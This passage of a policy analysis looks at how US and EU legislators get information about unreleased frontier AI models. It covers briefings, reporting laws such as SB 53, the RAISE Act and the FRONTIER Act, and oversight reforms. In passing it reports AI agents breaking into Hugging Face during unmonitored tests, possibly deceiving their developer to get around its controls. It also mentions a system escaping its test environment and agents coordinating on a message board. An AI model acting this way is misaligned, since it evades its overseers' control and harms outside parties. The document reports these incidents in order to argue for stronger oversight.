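Hearings, letters and bills have followed many of the private sessions, but in most cases there is another good explanation for them. For example, the most expensive recommendation in the roadmap that Schumer's group published in May 2024, after its nine forums, was to raise federal spending on civilian AI research to at least $32 billion a year. A national commission had already proposed that figure in 2021, two years before the forums began, so it did not originate in what technology executives told senators there. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who later took part in the first forum, so the industry may well have influenced the recommendation in other ways.

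The Mythos demonstration may have improved members' questions at the House hearing of 4 June 2026, but it probably did not prompt the hearing, since Andy Ogles, who chaired it, had missed the demonstration.

The committee's investigation of Chinese copying more closely fits what Anthropic wanted. But the White House was making the same accusations, so the committee had a reason to investigate even without Anthropic's encouragement. Jack Clark might have persuaded members in his private meeting with them, helped them with something they already meant to do, or made no difference, and the public record is consistent with all three.

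Altman's meetings with senators in July 2026 did not prevent the letters and Senate investigation that followed. Most of the legislators' questions came from OpenAI's public disclosures and the work of outside researchers. Altman may still have persuaded some senators to hold back, since there would be no record of letters they decided not to send.

The clearest link between a private conversation and a legislator's argument began with a government official rather than a company. Mark Warner used what the head of the NSA had told him about Mythos to argue for compulsory testing, and introduced a bill the next month. But the conversation may only have given him a vivid example for a view he already held.

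## Required reports and other ways to inform legislators

A company decides whether and when to brief legislators, and what to discuss. A law can remove these choices by requiring every large developer to report on the same subjects by the same dates, and by fining those that don't. Legislators can also learn more from a company's silence when they know a report was due. If a company had to send a risk assessment by 1 April and didn't, they can treat its absence as a warning, as Dye's theory would predict.

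California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring reports from developers of advanced AI. But the most sensitive reports go to officials in the executive branch, and the legislatures that passed the laws see much less.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before.

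The law is about *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A large developer has four main duties:

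1. It publishes a framework describing how it assesses and limits these risks, including risks from models it uses internally. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
2. By the time it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
3. Every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.
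4. It reports a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The quarterly summaries are the most relevant to unreleased models, but the law does not list what they must contain, and a company can choose a different "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. A company that had done no assessments would have nothing to summarise, although the state could fine it for not following its own framework.

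Only office staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use, and the public cannot request the summaries under the state's Public Records Act.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send California's legislators a yearly report on critical safety incidents that combines the cases and leaves out the companies' names. The attorney general must send them a similar report on warnings from employees. The office and the attorney general may also share individual incident reports and employees' warnings with the Legislature, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not provide for sharing the quarterly summaries with legislators, so they may never see the documents that deal most directly with unreleased models.

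The yearly report could also miss important events. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, or to have lost close to $1 billion. OpenAI might still have had to report it if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the break-in met that test.

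Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for the smallest of the large developers.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban might cover what an executive tells a legislator in private, because it is not limited to published documents. If so, it would go further than the federal false-statements law. But if nobody took notes at the meeting, the attorney general would struggle to prove what the executive said.

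Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits, starting in 2030, that would have provided a check on the reports, according to an analysis of late amendments to SB 53 prepared for the California Legislature. Before the bill passed, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with third-party evaluation as one of its main tools. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to hire any.

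### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 companies do not yet have to report under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to make it more specific, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and public reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

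Companies will send their incident reports and confidential quarterly summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can write rules, which could specify what a summary must contain. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no such general power. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. Hochul has said the new office will issue an annual report, which New York's legislators will be able to read, but they would have to persuade the office to tell them what is in the confidential summaries.

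The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A company's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Companies must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

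The model report is due before a company puts the model on the European market, so a prototype that never leaves the company might not need one. The maximum fines are much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

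The Commission is an executive body, and the elected European Parliament does not automatically receive the companies' reports. Members of Parliament can question the Commission about them, but officials must protect trade secrets when they answer.

### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

By early December 2026 no federal law had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though members of Congress had tried several times. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. A draft by Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's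 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats, who will control the next one, were still debating how to regulate AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so passing a new version of one of these bills could end its reporting rules.

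The FRONTIER Act would improve on SB 53 in some ways. As described in the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would:

- count a loss of control as a critical safety incident without requiring that anyone be hurt
- make the largest developers hire a licensed outside verifier, which could see their unredacted records at any time
- make the verifier alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk
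- allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million

Trahan's office promoted the bill with a release about an AI system that had just escaped its developer's test environment, saying an incident like that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, companies would send their reports on incidents and internal risks to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Congress would get a copy of every emergency order restricting a model, a report twice a year on how these orders were used, and a yearly GAO study of whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The summary does not provide for Congress to see the companies' own reports. The sponsors could fix this by adding the relevant committees to the list of recipients.

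### What a useful report would contain

Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies in detail what a company should disclose about the models it uses internally. Charnock and colleagues proposed questions on four subjects and considered why companies might not want to answer them.

| Subject | Example of what a company would report | Why it might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models differ from its public ones, for instance at hacking | Competitors could learn its research strategy |
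| Use | How long the models work without a human steering them | The answer could attract criticism from the public or regulators |
| Safeguards | Whether it has tested if a model can fool its monitors | Attackers could learn where the weaknesses are |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids, and who has access | The answer could expose poor management |

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators and outside evaluators would get the details. If companies could answer only a few questions, the researchers would ask about safeguards, differences from public models, plans for dealing with worrying behaviour, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

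The question about safeguards might have been useful before the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the tests without monitoring that it used elsewhere. But the proposal covers models that do important work inside the company, such as AI research or evaluating other models, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. If OpenAI's prototype did no other work, the company could reasonably have left it out. A legislature that borrowed these questions would need to extend them to models being tested.

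Companies can also give wrong answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify a report without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This seems too optimistic, because an honest report could delay a profitable release and nobody may ever discover a misleading one. A written claim is still easier to disprove than a spoken one, and an outside verifier with access to company records could check it much sooner.

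Some companies had already made plans to tell governments about dangerous models. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with "appropriate" authorities if a model posed a serious danger that the company had not dealt with. Anthropic's policy that year was firmer, committing the company to notify a relevant part of the US government when a model needed more than Anthropic's basic protections. Neither company promised to tell legislators.

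AI companies' safety frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company may do better or worse in practice. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies another reason to write vague promises that are hard to break.

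### Meeting logs and unclassified summaries

Legislators can also improve the briefings themselves. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, has campaigned for politicians to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Members of the European Parliament have had to do this since late 2023 for scheduled meetings about parliamentary business. They can keep a meeting private for a compelling reason, but must declare it to the Parliament's president, who can publish it later or without names.

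A similar log in Congress would show whether OpenAI ever gave Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez the briefing they requested in July 2026. It would also help people investigating share trades, and keeping it would take an aide only a few minutes a day.

The main objection to keeping more records is that companies will tell legislators less. This objection is weak against a log of dates, names and subjects, which doesn't record what anyone said, but stronger against publishing full notes. In the earlier example, a company with a dangerous flaw gained 1 by telling legislators but lost 3 if its customers found out. If the notes have a chance *q* of becoming public, the company can expect to gain 1 − 3*q* by admitting the flaw, so it will do so only if *q* is below one in three. A committee that wants frank answers can take notes, but it has to keep them secure.

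Drug companies need the FDA's approval, so they keep going to its meetings even though the agency writes minutes. AI companies do not need Congress's approval, and some might well stop offering briefings if it kept minutes. Legislators would lose less if a law already required those companies to report, because the reports would continue after the briefings stopped.

Unclassified summaries would help legislators who can't discuss a secret test with an outside expert. Advocates of these summaries include Merve Hickok and the five senators who wrote to the administration about export controls. Officials would have to write two versions and check that the public one was safe to release. They might object that even a short summary could help an adversary.

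A summary can also be too reassuring, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. Under SB 53, a company that removes information from a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. If officials did the same with their summaries, legislators would at least know what to ask about in a secured room.

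### Hearing from rivals and independent scientists

Committees could put the same written questions to a company, a competitor and an independent scientist to catch what the company leaves out. In a November 2026 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, urged the two candidates for majority leader to support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies how to verify claims about AI, praised the "strong auditing provisions" of the FRONTIER Act in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

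This would take more of the members' time, and somebody would have to pay the scientists. A company might also refuse to discuss an unreleased model in front of a competitor. The committee could meet the companies separately, but it would then have to avoid revealing one company's secrets while questioning the other.

Competitors would be useful critics only where their interests conflict. For example, an independent scientist would be a better critic than OpenAI or Anthropic on whether federal agencies should use AI models.

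### Technical help for Congress

Demand Progress, a group that campaigns on civil liberties and government reform, has urged the House to let each member have an aide cleared for the most closely held secrets. Such an aide could have helped Jay Rockefeller, who could not consult his staff about the NSA's surveillance programme. The House would have to pay for more background checks, and opponents fear that each additional cleared aide will make a leak more likely.

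A security clearance does not give an aide technical knowledge, and nobody needs a clearance to discuss an ordinary company briefing. Most offices would gain more from an aide who understands AI than from one with a clearance, if they could afford to hire one. To hire such aides, Congress has to compete with the AI companies they would be questioning.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical subjects such as nuclear weapons, energy and medicine. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. The new Republican majority was cutting spending, and critics complained that the office was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere.

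Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Representative Mark Takano of California has led attempts to do so. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to restart the office, but the Senate did not agree. The law lets the office's board subpoena documents if a majority of its members vote to do so. A revived office could therefore demand a company's test records instead of waiting for the company to show it a model.

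The complaint that the office worked too slowly is more serious for AI than for most of its old subjects. Its major studies often took more than a year, and by then a company could have replaced the model in question. The office would do better to keep a few specialists ready to read a company's answers before a briefing and attend it with the members. GAO already employs scientists who assess technology for Congress, so giving that team more staff might be quicker than reviving the office. But GAO has had to postpone at least one request about AI because its staff were busy.

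Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI with the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. At present, a company could give several committees slightly different accounts without anyone comparing them, and a select committee could make that comparison. The existing committees might resist giving up authority, although Hickenlooper said the new one would complement their work.

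### Employees who contradict a briefing

An employee may know that an executive told legislators something wrong. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. State legislators are not among those recipients, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

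The ban on misleading statements may give these employees a way around the problem. Suppose an executive tells a senator that a model has never escaped its test environment, and a safety engineer knows that it has. If the statement misrepresented a catastrophic risk, the engineer could report it to the attorney general as a violation of SB 53. The attorney general could then send the report to the Legislature or the federal government. An engineer who wasn't at the briefing would first have to find out what the executive said, which is another reason to keep a record of briefings.

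An older California law protects other employees who report violations or who testify to a public body during an investigation, hearing or inquiry. An informal briefing might not count as any of these.

In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers or violations, including to Congress. The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

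Companies can object that an employee may reveal trade secrets, or may raise a false alarm because they have seen only part of the evidence. Legislators would need time and technical help to tell serious warnings from mistaken ones. But executives may also see only part of the evidence, as OpenAI's slow response to its agents' message board suggests.
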